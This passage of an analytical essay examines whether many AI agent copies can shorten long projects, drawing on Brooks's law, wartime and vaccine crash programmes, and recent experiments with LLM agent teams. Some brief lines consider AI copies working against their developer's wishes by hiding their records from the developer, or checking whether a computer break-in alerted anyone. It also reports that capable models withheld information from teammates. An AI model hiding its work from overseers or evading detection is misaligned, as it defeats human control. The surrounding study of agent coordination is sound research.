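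The simpler of their two systems is a single agent that writes code, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. With GPT-5 on a benchmark called Clever, it was better to continue one run up to about 22 model calls. Beyond that, two separate attempts solved more problems than one attempt of twice the length. For a given budget, attempts of between 6 and 16 rounds worked best. An agent that has not succeeded by then has probably settled on an approach that doesn't work, and a fresh copy may choose another. The gain from separate attempts also shows that copies do not always fail on the same problems, at least when they can test their work.

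The other system breaks the proof into smaller goals and gives them to several copies at once. If a copy finds that its goal can't be proved, it requests a change to the program, and the system keeps the proofs that still apply to the new version. With this system, continuing one run was the better choice up to about 1,200 calls. Each new copy inherited proofs that Lean had already checked, so it could build on them without knowing how they were found.

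However, sharing results this way did not make the system better overall. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system solved 67% of the problems in another benchmark, Verina, while 16 independent attempts by the simple agent solved 74%. Of the four leading models tested on both systems, only Gemini 3 Pro did better with the one that shared results.

Gloeckle and colleagues also tested ways to schedule redundant copies. Launching eight at once on every goal is faster than launching them one by one but wastes calls on easy goals. Launching them in stages of one, one, two and four was almost as fast as launching all eight together and used almost as few calls as launching them one by one.

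### Mistakes found many steps later

A proof checker can miss a mistake in a specification. Gloeckle and colleagues asked models for a verified version of Heapsort, a well-known sorting method. The models failed until people divided the task into three routines and wrote a specification for each. More than 350 subagents then produced a program that passed every check, but when the researchers read it, they found a second, slower sorting method in it. Neither the people nor the models had noticed that one routine's specification did not say it left part of the list unchanged. The main routine could not rely on this, so it sorted the list again.

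In most projects the checks are much weaker. Suppose the checker in the three-try chain accepts every right result but also one wrong result in ten. The chance that all 20 steps are right falls from 98% to 79%, and about 20% of projects finish with an undetected mistake. Unlimited tries would raise the 79% only to 80%.

A hidden mistake also undermines redundancy in later steps. If step 5 is wrong and the problem appears only at step 18, all three copies at step 18 start from the same faulty work, and probably all fail. Somebody then has to trace the fault back to step 5 and redo the 14 steps from there through step 18 in order, so a 20-step project takes 34 steps. Agents do not seem to be good at finding and fixing their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from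 the first one.

How soon a mistake shows depends on the kind of step. Copies can see immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, and try again if it failed. But they may not find out whether the attempt alerted someone until many steps later, when it is too late to redo the attempt.

### What is lost at a handoff

People who work on a project for months learn a lot that they never write down, such as why they chose one design over another or which fixes they have already tried. A new AI copy can learn about the project only from what earlier copies left behind.

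In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how handoffs affect programming work. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 tasks and had a successor continue from the same files. Some successors received only the files, while others also received a full log of the earlier work or notes made from that log. Successors with the log or notes needed a median of 20% to 59% fewer actions and tool results. The effect on success was smaller. When both agents were the same model, the successor solved 46% of the tasks with the files alone and 51% to 53% with the log or notes.

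Successors that received only the files had the most trouble when the earlier agent had just seen a test fail and begun to respond. The files did not show what the agent had tested, what had failed or why it had changed the code. The models were small, and the main comparisons are between handover methods, so these comparisons do not show how much better one uninterrupted agent would have done.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, makes that comparison in 56 small text-based games with hidden rules, such as how to set two dials based on a set of lamps. One agent played each game eight times (eight "lives") and remembered everything. In the relay, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space in principle, because people had described the complete rules of every game within the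 same limit.

All six models learned less in the relay. After eight lives, the relay had learned about as much as the single agent had after four (2.5 to 4.1, depending on the model). In these games, handing over by short notes roughly doubled the number of steps needed to learn the same amount.

Liu then changed one part of the relay at a time. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, in the second half of the ten games where its relay lost most.

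| Who plays, and with what information | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent that remembers everything | 4.24 |
| A new agent each life, with the full record of earlier lives | 4.29 |
| A new agent each life, with a short note written from the full record | 3.47 |
| A new agent each life, with a short note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Replacing the agent did not hurt performance. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries, and the same was true of GPT-6 Astra. Liu's explanation is that a player can discover some rules only by comparing several lives. An agent that has seen one life doesn't know which observations will matter, so it leaves them out, and no later agent can recover them. There was almost no loss in games that GPT-6.1 Sol could work out within two lives.

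When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Such errors made up only about 6% of the facts in later notes. Asking for a more careful note, with evidence or a list of open questions, hardly helped, but raising the length limit from 300 to 1,500 characters increased the score from 1.65 to 3.83.

### When a written record is enough

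The strongest evidence that a relay can replace one long-running agent is that new agents given the full record did as well as the agent that had been present throughout. Performance depended on access to the evidence rather than on continuous presence. A relay should therefore work well when a short text can completely describe the state of the project, as with the disks in the puzzle, or when a checker has confirmed the inherited results, as with Lean's proofs. It should also work well for translation if someone keeps a list of agreed terms.

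Debugging a complex system, or doing research whose results nobody yet understands, is more like Liu's difficult games. The important clue may be a detail from weeks ago that no one thought worth noting. A full log would contain it, but the log could be very long. KC and Budathoki's logs had a median length of about 87,000 characters, from tasks rated at 15 minutes to four hours of human work. At 87,000 characters per hour, six months of work would produce about 90 million characters, probably far more than a copy could read at once. The copy would have to search the log, and it might not know what to search for. Liu's experiment did not test this, because its records covered at most seven short lives. Liu also does not claim that losses of the same size occur in real software projects.

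A single agent that runs for months faces much the same problem. Once its history no longer fits in its context, it has to summarise its own work. Many current systems do this by adding new events to the last summary, the method that lost most in Liu's games. The single agent's advantage over a relay is therefore largest on projects that are too long for one of today's copies but short enough to fit in its own context. On longer projects, both depend on how well they keep and search their records.

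For copies working against their developer's wishes, the record is also a weakness. They would have to store it where every successor could find it but the developer could not, and if they lost it, they could lose months of work.

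## What Brooks's law and crash programmes show about human projects

Human teams faced these limits long before AI agents did. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks (1975) drew on his experience managing OS/360, an operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and he estimated that it took 5,000 person-years from 1963 through 1966. He concluded that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim now known as Brooks's law.

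### The parts of the argument

Brooks objected to measuring the size of a job in person-months because extra people can replace months only when workers can divide the job and do their parts without talking to each other. He wrote that this is true of picking cotton but not even roughly true of writing an operating system.

Some work cannot be divided among workers. A pregnancy takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it, and Brooks thought many software tasks were similar because debugging is sequential.

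Newcomers also need training in the technology, the goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Each person needs all of it, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of people who join.

If every worker has to coordinate with every other, communication grows faster than the number of workers. A team of n workers has n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 45 for ten workers and 499,500 for a thousand. Suppose a job that takes one person 1,040 hours, or six months, divides perfectly, except that each pair of workers must spend an hour talking. Each of n workers then spends 1,040/n hours on the job and n − 1 hours talking. The job finishes fastest with about 32 workers, who need about 64 hours. A hundred workers need 109 hours, and a thousand need 1,000 hours, almost as long as one person working alone.

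Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling a software project was to spend a third of the time on planning, a sixth on coding, a quarter on testing components and a quarter on testing the whole system once every component was ready. Even if extra programmers reduced the coding time to nothing, the schedule would be only a sixth shorter. Few of the projects he examined had set aside half their time for testing, but most ended up spending that much on it.

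*The Mythical Man-Month* gives an example in which adding people doesn't make a late project finish sooner. Three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first month's work takes them two months. Nine person-months remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two keep working. That leaves seven person-months of work for five people with one month to go. Brooks concluded that the project would take five months, the same as if nobody had joined.

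Training accounts for only part of that delay, since five people could do the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months and finish after 4.4 months. The rest comes from redividing the work from three parts into five, which wastes some of what the team has already done, and from longer system testing. Brooks gave no figures for either, but together they would have to add about three person-months of work to cancel out the gain from adding people.

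### How far the law holds

Brooks introduced his law with the words "Oversimplifying outrageously". His more careful version is that a project's sequential constraints determine how many months it takes, and the number of independent subtasks determines how many people can work on it. A manager can therefore use fewer people over more months, but cannot always finish sooner by adding people.

The software consultant Steve McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, doubted that Brooks's law holds even as a rule of thumb. He cited a report that business software projects overran their schedules by 120% on average. If a project hires people and then misses its revised deadline, the deadline may have been unrealistic, and the project might have finished even later without the new staff. He thought it absurd that three people could do so much in two months that newcomers would need a month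 to catch up. In his view, the law applies only near the end of a project, and managers tend to believe they are near the end long before they are.

Later studies support a weaker version of Brooks's law. In 1991, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick simulated a medium-sized project and found that adding people always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Stutzke examined a real project that doubled its staff after falling behind and still met its original deadline. Newcomers slow a team down at first and speed it up afterwards, so whether they help depends on how much of the project is left.

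### One designing mind

A small expert team has fewer communication channels, but Brooks calculated that it would be too slow for a project the size of OS/360. If ten people were each seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, and easier communication gave them another factor of seven, they would still have needed ten years.

Brooks's remedy was a "surgical team", an idea he took from Harlan Mills of IBM. A chief programmer designs and writes the program, and a deputy knows all of the code. The other eight members support them, for example by building tools or preparing tests. If 200 people are organised this way, only the 20 chief programmers need to coordinate. Above them, an architect specifies how the whole system should work for its users, because Brooks believed that a coherent design had to come from one mind or very few. He had little evidence that surgical teams work, citing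 only one small trial, which went extremely well.

Brooks had better evidence for keeping design in a few hands, from what he called a multimillion-dollar mistake. Ten architects offered to write the specifications for OS/360 in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Another manager said that his 150 programmers could do it on time and would otherwise sit idle, and Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late, so 15 times as many people took the same ten months the architects had asked for. Their specifications were also worse, and Brooks estimated that the resulting inconsistencies added a year to debugging.

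### Does output grow faster or slower than the team?

Researchers have since looked for these effects in open-source projects, whose public records show who changed which file and when. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. It divided each project's history into five-day windows and compared the number of commits (sets of submitted changes) with the number of developers active in each window. On average, output grew as the number of developers to the power of 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about 2.5 times as much. The effect was strongest in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers in total.

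Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in 58 large projects with more than 30,000 developers between them. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) quotes exponents from that study which imply that doubling the team reduced commits per member by about 40%, so the whole team produced only about a fifth more. Team size explained only 8% to 44% of the variation in productivity, depending on the measure. Productivity fell most steeply in projects where developers increasingly had to build on each other's changes. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) treats this pattern as a sign that coordination was taking more effort.

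The two research groups defined a team differently. Sornette and colleagues counted people active in a given five-day period, whereas Scholtes and colleagues counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days. A large team by the second definition may include many people who have stopped contributing, which lowers output per member even if members don't slow each other down.

Maillart and Sornette mainly blamed the choice of projects, because their own sample was mostly small projects. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) tested this by applying both methods to both samples. The table shows in how many projects output grew faster than the team.

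| Method | Sornette's sample | Scholtes's sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without its filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method made more difference than the choice of projects, and Gut and Goldman found a source of bias in each method. They could reproduce Sornette's averages only by leaving out periods in which the link between team size and output was not statistically significant, which removes many of the weakest effects. Scholtes's data included the first days of each project, when developers often upload code they had written earlier, so a very small team appears to have produced a huge amount. Correcting both problems and pooling the samples halved the gap between the two sets of results.

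Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations for why an open-source project's total output can grow faster than its group of developers. One, which matters for AI copies, is that a few developers do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive. If contributions are uneven enough, this alone can produce the effect, but it does not seem to be the whole explanation. In their main example, the Apache web server, the distribution of contributions predicts an exponent of about 1.1, but the measured exponent was 1.5. Their other explanation is that one developer's change may prompt changes by others. It is also possible that busy periods attract more developers, rather than the reverse.

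*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, 2022) investigated the dispute using a larger collection of projects. Gut and Goldman report that in this collection, teams of fewer than 20 became slightly more productive as they grew, while larger teams became less productive. People were also less productive when more of their edits were to other people's code. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) set out to repeat the analysis on ten of the more than 200 projects, and notes that part of the original code is missing.

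Gut and Goldman also summarise a study by Murić and colleagues, which found that small open-source projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work, much as in Brooks's surgical teams. Lavazza and colleagues used company data and mostly found no statistically clear effect of scale.

Together, these studies suggest that groups of up to about 20 people can gain from growing and that much larger ones usually lose some output per person. None of them measured how team size affects the time needed to finish a fixed project, which is what Brooks's law is about.

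### Buying time with money

Kelley and Walker's critical-path method also helps planners decide where to spend money on speed, since a job costs more the closer it gets to its minimum, or crash, duration. The planner shortens the job on the critical path that is cheapest to speed up, until another chain of jobs becomes equally long. After that, the planner has to shorten either a job on each chain or a job that both chains share.

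In the earlier software project, one module taking 90 hours instead of 60 raised the span to 210 hours. Suppose it costs $100 to take an hour off any module and $400 to take an hour off integration. The cheapest way to save the first 30 hours is to shorten the long module, which costs $3,000. All ten modules then take 60 hours, so saving another hour on the modules would mean shortening all ten, at a cost of $1,000, and it is cheaper to shorten integration for $400. The cost of saving each further hour rises as more chains become critical.

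Past some point, spending more money also seems to stop shortening a project. The software engineer Barry Boehm studied 63 projects, mostly in aerospace, and found that the cheapest schedule in months was about 2.5 times the cube root of the work in person-months. Hardly any project finished in less than three-quarters of that time, however many people it had. For 1,000 person-months of work, the cheapest schedule is 25 months and the practical minimum is about 19. The rule is an empirical pattern and may not hold for very large systems. It predicts a minimum of about six years for OS/360, but IBM did most of the work in four, possibly because the system consisted of many programs that separate groups could write.

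The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, saved time by developing several ways of enriching uranium at once, along with reactors to make plutonium, before anyone knew which would work. It also began to build factories before the research was complete. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, construction of the gaseous-diffusion plant began before anyone had a satisfactory material for the porous barriers on which the process depended.

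This shortened the chain from research to construction, but the plants still had to run for months to accumulate enough uranium for one bomb. By 1945 the rival enrichment methods had become successive steps, with the thermal-diffusion plant feeding the gaseous-diffusion plant, which fed the electromagnetic one. The programme cost about $2 billion, more than half of it spent at Oak Ridge. Its leaders gave up on centrifuges for enrichment, and in 1944 they abandoned a plutonium bomb design after discovering that it would detonate too early. By the end of 1946 the government had closed the thermal-diffusion plant and most of the electromagnetic one.

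Covid-19 vaccine developers used a similar approach in 2020. They started later phases of trials while still monitoring volunteers from earlier ones, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A company would normally finish one phase and study the results before paying for the next, and build up production only once it expected approval. Moderna gave its first trial dose in March, started a final-phase trial with 30,000 people in July and received emergency authorisation in the United States in December.

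A larger Covid-19 vaccine trial reaches the required number of infections sooner, so extra volunteers saved time. They could not shorten the 28 days between Moderna's two doses, or the median of two months' follow-up that the US regulator wanted after the last dose. Some of the early spending went to vaccines that failed. Australia ordered 51 million doses of a University of Queensland vaccine, but cancelled the order in December 2020 because the vaccine caused false positives in HIV tests. Merck dropped both of its candidates the following month.

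Both programmes risked starting work before they had the results it depended on. AI copies can do the same cheaply when the work is text or code, but when each option needs its own factory or clinical trial, extra copies do little to reduce the cost.

### Which parts apply to AI copies

Using AI copies changes the training part of Brooks's law most. All copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers the model learned in its own training), so a new copy has the same general skills as the others. It still needs to learn about the project, but an operator can give it the same documents, or even the full context of a working copy, so no experienced colleague has to stop to teach it. With instant training, the five workers in Brooks's example would finish after 3.8 months instead of 4.4, not counting the extra effort of dividing and testing the work. They would meet the four-month deadline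 if this extra effort took no more than one person-month.

An AI system that obtained a lot of computing power late in a project could therefore use it almost at once, while a human organisation would need weeks or months to prepare its recruits. This advantage depends on good records. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, recalls about half a dozen projects that companies moved from one laboratory to another. Each time, the new team in effect started again, despite having good documentation and some of the original staff. In Liu's games, by contrast, new agents needed only the full record, but that record was short enough to read completely.

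Copies still need communication channels, because the way a project is divided determines who needs to know what. They can exchange messages much faster than people, but in the 1,040-hour job, communication that is a hundred times faster supports a team only ten times as large. If each pair needed 36 seconds together instead of an hour, the fastest team would have about 320 members instead of 32 and would finish in 6.4 hours instead of 64. Messages also take up space in each copy's context, and somebody still has to merge the results.

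Good interfaces between modules reduce the number of communication channels among people or AI copies, so sharing everything with every copy is not necessarily best. The OS/360 project gave each programmer the full project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed hiding the inside of each module from everyone except its own programmers. Brooks dismissed this proposal in 1975, but twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right.

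Unpartitionable work stays unpartitionable. Debugging and system testing are as sequential for copies as they were for Brooks's programmers.

Brooks's own account of what goes wrong provides the strongest argument that copies will coordinate better than people. Human programmers must talk out their differences of judgement, and they also have competing interests, such as getting more memory for their own part of the program. Copies of one model start with the same habits and have no careers to protect, so a thousand of them might come closer to one designing mind than any human team of that size. Their operator can also shut down idle copies, which removes the pressure that led Brooks to give 150 programmers a job for ten. However, copies with identical weights can still choose incompatible designs if they have read different files, so even a team of copies probably needs an architect.

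The similarity of AI copies is a disadvantage when a project needs criticism or new ideas. Brooks wanted the chief programmer's deputy to question the design, but a copy of the designer may well overlook the same mistakes. On questions with short answers, Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams of 30 copies were worth fewer than two independent ones after debate. Copies of one model also lack the large differences in ability that might help bigger open-source groups. If a project's leaders want to try several routes at once, as the Manhattan Project's did, the copies may all suggest the same one. Assigning each copy a different route would help, provided that whoever chooses the routes can think of the right one.

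## Controlled experiments with teams of language-model agents

Since 2025, several research groups have given the same tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents. These experiments can keep the model and the task fixed and change only the team, whereas records of human projects mix the effect of team size with differences between people and jobs. Some experiments measure how much sooner a team finishes. Others measure the quality of a team's work when the whole team can use no more computation than a single agent. A team can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

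### Speed-ups on tasks with known dependencies

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested Amdahl's law directly in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*. Each team had one to five copies of the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team wrote code for one of three jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, or a drawing made with code. Every job had 20 subtasks, each with its own test, and came in three versions. In the highly parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, ten subtasks formed a chain and the other ten were independent. In the highly serial version, 16 subtasks depended on one another.

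In the first experiment, the researchers assigned each subtask to an agent in advance. They counted 90%, 50% and 20% of the work in the three versions as parallel, so Amdahl's law limits the speed-ups from five agents to 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. The measured speed-ups followed the same order, and teams gained almost nothing when only 20% of the work was parallel. When 90% was parallel, teams were 2.19 times as fast as one agent overall, significantly below the limit of 3.6. The shortfall came mainly from teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not significantly below the limit.

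The span, which in the mixed version is the ten-step chain, gives the correct limit for these jobs. Amdahl's law can set the limit too low because it assumes that everyone else waits while one worker does the serial part. In the mixed version, one agent could work through the chain while another did the ten independent subtasks. If all the subtasks took equally long, two agents would finish twice as fast as one, which is a greater speed-up than the law allows for five agents.

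Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, measured speed-ups on tasks that agents carry out by clicking and typing on a computer desktop, such as finding the cheapest offer in several online shops. A planner, GPT-5.4, divides each task among up to five workers, which are copies of the model Seed-1.8. Each worker has its own desktop and can exchange files through a shared folder. The planner waits for every worker to report before it starts the next round, so the researchers calculate the length of the critical path by adding up the busiest worker's steps in each round. The table gives their results for 51 tasks.

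| Workers | Tasks solved | Steps on the critical path | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 60.5 | 0.63 million |
| 3 | 39.2% | 39.0 | 0.71 million |
| 5 | 39.2% | 33.3 | 0.73 million |

Five workers shortened the critical path by a factor of 1.8, used 16% more tokens and solved one fewer task. Amdahl's law fits the results for both three and five workers if about 45% of the work is serial, which would limit the speed-up to a factor of about 2.2 for any number of workers.

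That is a high serial fraction for tasks chosen to suit parallel work. Of the full set of 233 tasks, Yu and colleagues classify 164 as having fully independent parts and only 19 as serial. But even an easily divided task usually starts with a serial step. In one successful run, a single worker had to open the shared folder and report that it held five workbooks before the planner could assign one to each of five workers. The count also leaves out the planner's time between rounds, so the real time saving was probably smaller.

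Extra workers did not make the system more accurate either. On the 51 tasks, Seed-1.8 alone solved 17.6%, and adding a planner while keeping a single worker raised this to 41.2%. The gain came from the planner, which breaks the task up and writes complete instructions for each piece. When the researchers took away the complete instructions and told five workers only to continue or finish, the success rate fell from 39.2% to 27.5%. On the full set, the system solved 46.4% of tasks, compared with 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but that lead is not evidence that extra workers helped.

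### When agents divide the work themselves

Mieczkowski and colleagues planned the work for their agents in the first experiment, so its speed-ups leave out the time planning takes. In their second experiment, the agents had to choose subtasks and agree on them by exchanging messages. The median speed-up over all jobs and team sizes fell from 1.36 to 0.88, which means a typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than a single agent.

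The agents often interfered with each other's work. Two would edit the same file at once, and one would silently overwrite the other's changes. Some agents replaced a file a teammate had written in an earlier round, and some started writing a function before the functions it relied on existed. Self-organised teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned work. The self-organised teams also sent far more messages and had more rounds in which an agent discussed the work without completing any of it.

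Programmers usually avoid overwriting each other's work by giving everyone a separate copy of the files and merging the copies later. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, compared this method with their own system, STORM. Their main benchmark, Commit0-Lite, consists of 16 real Python libraries with the working code taken out and the tests left in. A manager agent divides the missing code among several "engineers", which are copies of the same model.

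Separate files keep the engineers from disturbing each other, but incompatible decisions go unnoticed until the merge. One engineer may write code that calls a function while another changes how that function works. Each version runs on its own, but the two fail when combined. In STORM, all engineers edit the same files. The system records which version of each file an engineer has read. If any of those files has changed when the engineer submits an edit, the system rejects the edit and shows the engineer what changed. Engineers also put a one-line comment above each change to explain its purpose.

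The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with four engineers in each team.

| Set-up | Share of all tests passed | Average share per library |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.7% | 66.4% |
| Team with separate files, merged later | 24.6% | 63.8% |
| Team with STORM | 46.2% | 82.5% |

The difference was largest on libraries whose files depended heavily on each other, where teams with separate files averaged 36%, a single agent 60% and STORM 71%. Much of the performance lost to coordination in other experiments may therefore come from poor tools, which developers can improve, rather than from the dependencies themselves. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, the STORM team passed more tests in total, but the single agent had the higher average per library.

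Better tools also can't create independent tasks when the work has none. When the manager could use up to four engineers, 22% of first-round tasks shared files with another engineer's task. With up to eight engineers, the figure was 35%, and the share of edits that passed review fell from 81% to 67%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the manager's ability to divide the work limited larger teams more than STORM did.

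The models' own behaviour can also make a team perform worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on a non-coding task in which they were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by helping one another. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

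This is evidence against the idea that AI agents will coordinate well because they have no careers or budgets to defend. But the behaviour seems fairly easy to change. Small rewards for sharing helped the models that had been withholding information, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed for lack of skill.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

Self-organised teams had one advantage in the experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, which was that their slowest agents lagged less far behind. An agent that takes much longer than its teammates can hold up everyone whose work depends on it. The researchers measured how much longer the slowest agent took in each round than the average agent. The median gap was 2.64 seconds when work was assigned in advance and 1.42 seconds when agents could choose, because a fast agent could pick up work that a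 slow one had not yet begun. The gap grew with team size under both arrangements. Among teams with assigned work, it was more than twice as large on mixed jobs as on highly parallel ones.

A few seconds matter little on their own, but these subtasks were tiny. If a step in a long project takes one day on average but the slowest of many copies takes three, and every copy must finish each step before any can start the next, the project takes three times as long as it would if every copy took the average time. Yu and colleagues identify this weakness in their own system, where the planner can't start a new round until the last worker has reported.

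Large data centres deal with stragglers by giving a late task to a second machine and accepting whichever result arrives first. A team of copies could do the same, though some work would be duplicated. This redundancy helps only when the delay is due to chance, such as a slow server. If a step takes long because it is hard, the second copy will probably be slow too. The team could also have a coordinator that assigns the work at the start and reassigns it when an agent falls behind, which should avoid most of the file conflicts without making every agent wait for the slowest one.

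### Quality on a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues asked whether a team of agents does better work than a single agent allowed as much computation as the whole team (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025; journal version titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, 2026). The study covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, using nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

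Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents have no contact and the system joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out the work and checks the results. Members of a decentralised team debate, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct contact between members. The table shows how the best and worst team designs compared with a single agent on each benchmark. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +80.8%.

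| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
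| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, teams did about as well as a single agent. Their best and worst results were consistent with the dependencies in the tasks. Teams did best in financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's official filings while others look at the news and at its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. They did worst in PlanCraft, where an agent making a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and then crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third was necessary, since the recipe takes a single look-up and every agent can see the inventory.

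The falls of 39% to 70% in PlanCraft are losses of quality and don't show that teams were slower. Each trial had an average budget of only 4,800 tokens, which a team had to share among its members and partly use for messages, leaving less for thinking about the task. Someone with plenty of computing power could give every member the full budget. And a team that only matches a single agent's score on the same budget may still finish much sooner, as Yu and colleagues' workers did. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore more useful for deciding whether a team is worth the computing power it uses than for estimating how fast a thousand copies could complete a project.

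#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also report a rule of thumb: when a single agent already solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents makes the results worse. The rule comes from a statistical formula fitted to all 260 combinations. If P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the effect of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

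This is zero at P = 0.17, or a score of about 45%. The formula predicts that adding agents helps below that point and hurts above it.

The exact threshold is much less certain than it looks. The 0.040 has a confidence interval of −0.074 to 0.155, so it is not statistically different from zero. The 0.236 is no longer significant once the researchers correct for testing 19 effects, so they call it a suggestive pattern. But the rule gave the right answer for 94% of the 16 pairs of model and benchmark they checked on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, although they used only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

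With only six benchmarks, it is also hard to separate the effect of a high starting score from the effect of serial work. PlanCraft has both, so either could explain the teams' losses. The starting score on Workbench is well above the threshold, yet the best team design still gained slightly. The starting scores on browsing and command-line tasks are well below it, yet most team designs gained little or did worse.

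The full formula predicts 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373) for combinations left out of the fitting. A much simpler formula, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, predicts 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost no predictive power. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues gave each team design the same value for each measure on every benchmark, so these values cannot show that a centralised team coordinates well on finance and badly on planning. The formula is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It correctly identified the best of the five designs for 87% of the combinations left out.

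#### How much errors spread

According to Kim and colleagues, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures are estimates, from the logs, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not ratios of failure rates. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralised teams the ratio was almost exactly 1.

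Independent teams also had an unusual handicap, because nothing in their design compared the members' answers or chose between them. A team whose members test their results or at least vote would probably lose less, although copies of one model often give the same wrong answer. The other designs reduced some kinds of error. Centralised teams, for example, were much less likely to lose track of facts they had already established. But hybrid teams, which had the most elaborate rules, had the most coordination failures.

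### More work in the same time

Kim and colleagues kept the budget fixed as teams grew, whereas Liu and colleagues gave each additional engineer in STORM its own budget. The table shows the results on Commit0-Lite with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Maximum number of engineers | Average number used | Share of all tests passed | Average share per library | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 38.2% | 71.3% | $199 |
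| 4 | 3.6 | 46.4% | 83.3% | $292 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 69.7% | 87.1% | $429 |

All three set-ups took about 13 hours for the 16 libraries, so larger teams got more done in the same time. This resembles Gustafson's answer to Amdahl, in which extra processors are used to solve a larger problem. Going from four to eight engineers helped mainly on Babel and Jinja, two libraries with thousands of tests. On simple libraries, the manager used only two engineers even when eight were available.

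These results do not show that a team finishes a fixed job faster. Liu and colleagues' efficiency figures imply that the single agent needed about 6.5 hours and $66 for all 16 libraries, half the time of the teams and less than a quarter of the cost of four engineers. It achieved much less, but it was limited to 100 rounds of work. Four engineers and their manager could use up to 690 rounds in total, because each engineer could do up to two tasks of 80 rounds each and the manager had another 50 rounds. None of the comparisons gave a single agent that many rounds, so one agent might have reached the same score given enough time.

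Still, a limit on how long one agent can work is realistic for models with a short time horizon. If copies become unreliable after a certain number of rounds, a team provides more reliable rounds than a single copy, even if it saves no time. A relay could do the same, and comparing a STORM team with a relay given the same total number of rounds would show how much of the gain comes from working in parallel.

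### The token cost of a team

How efficiently a team uses tokens depends strongly on whether it suits the task. In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiments, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent on the highly serial jobs, but were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size, but speed did not. The agents used some of those tokens to send each other encouragement.

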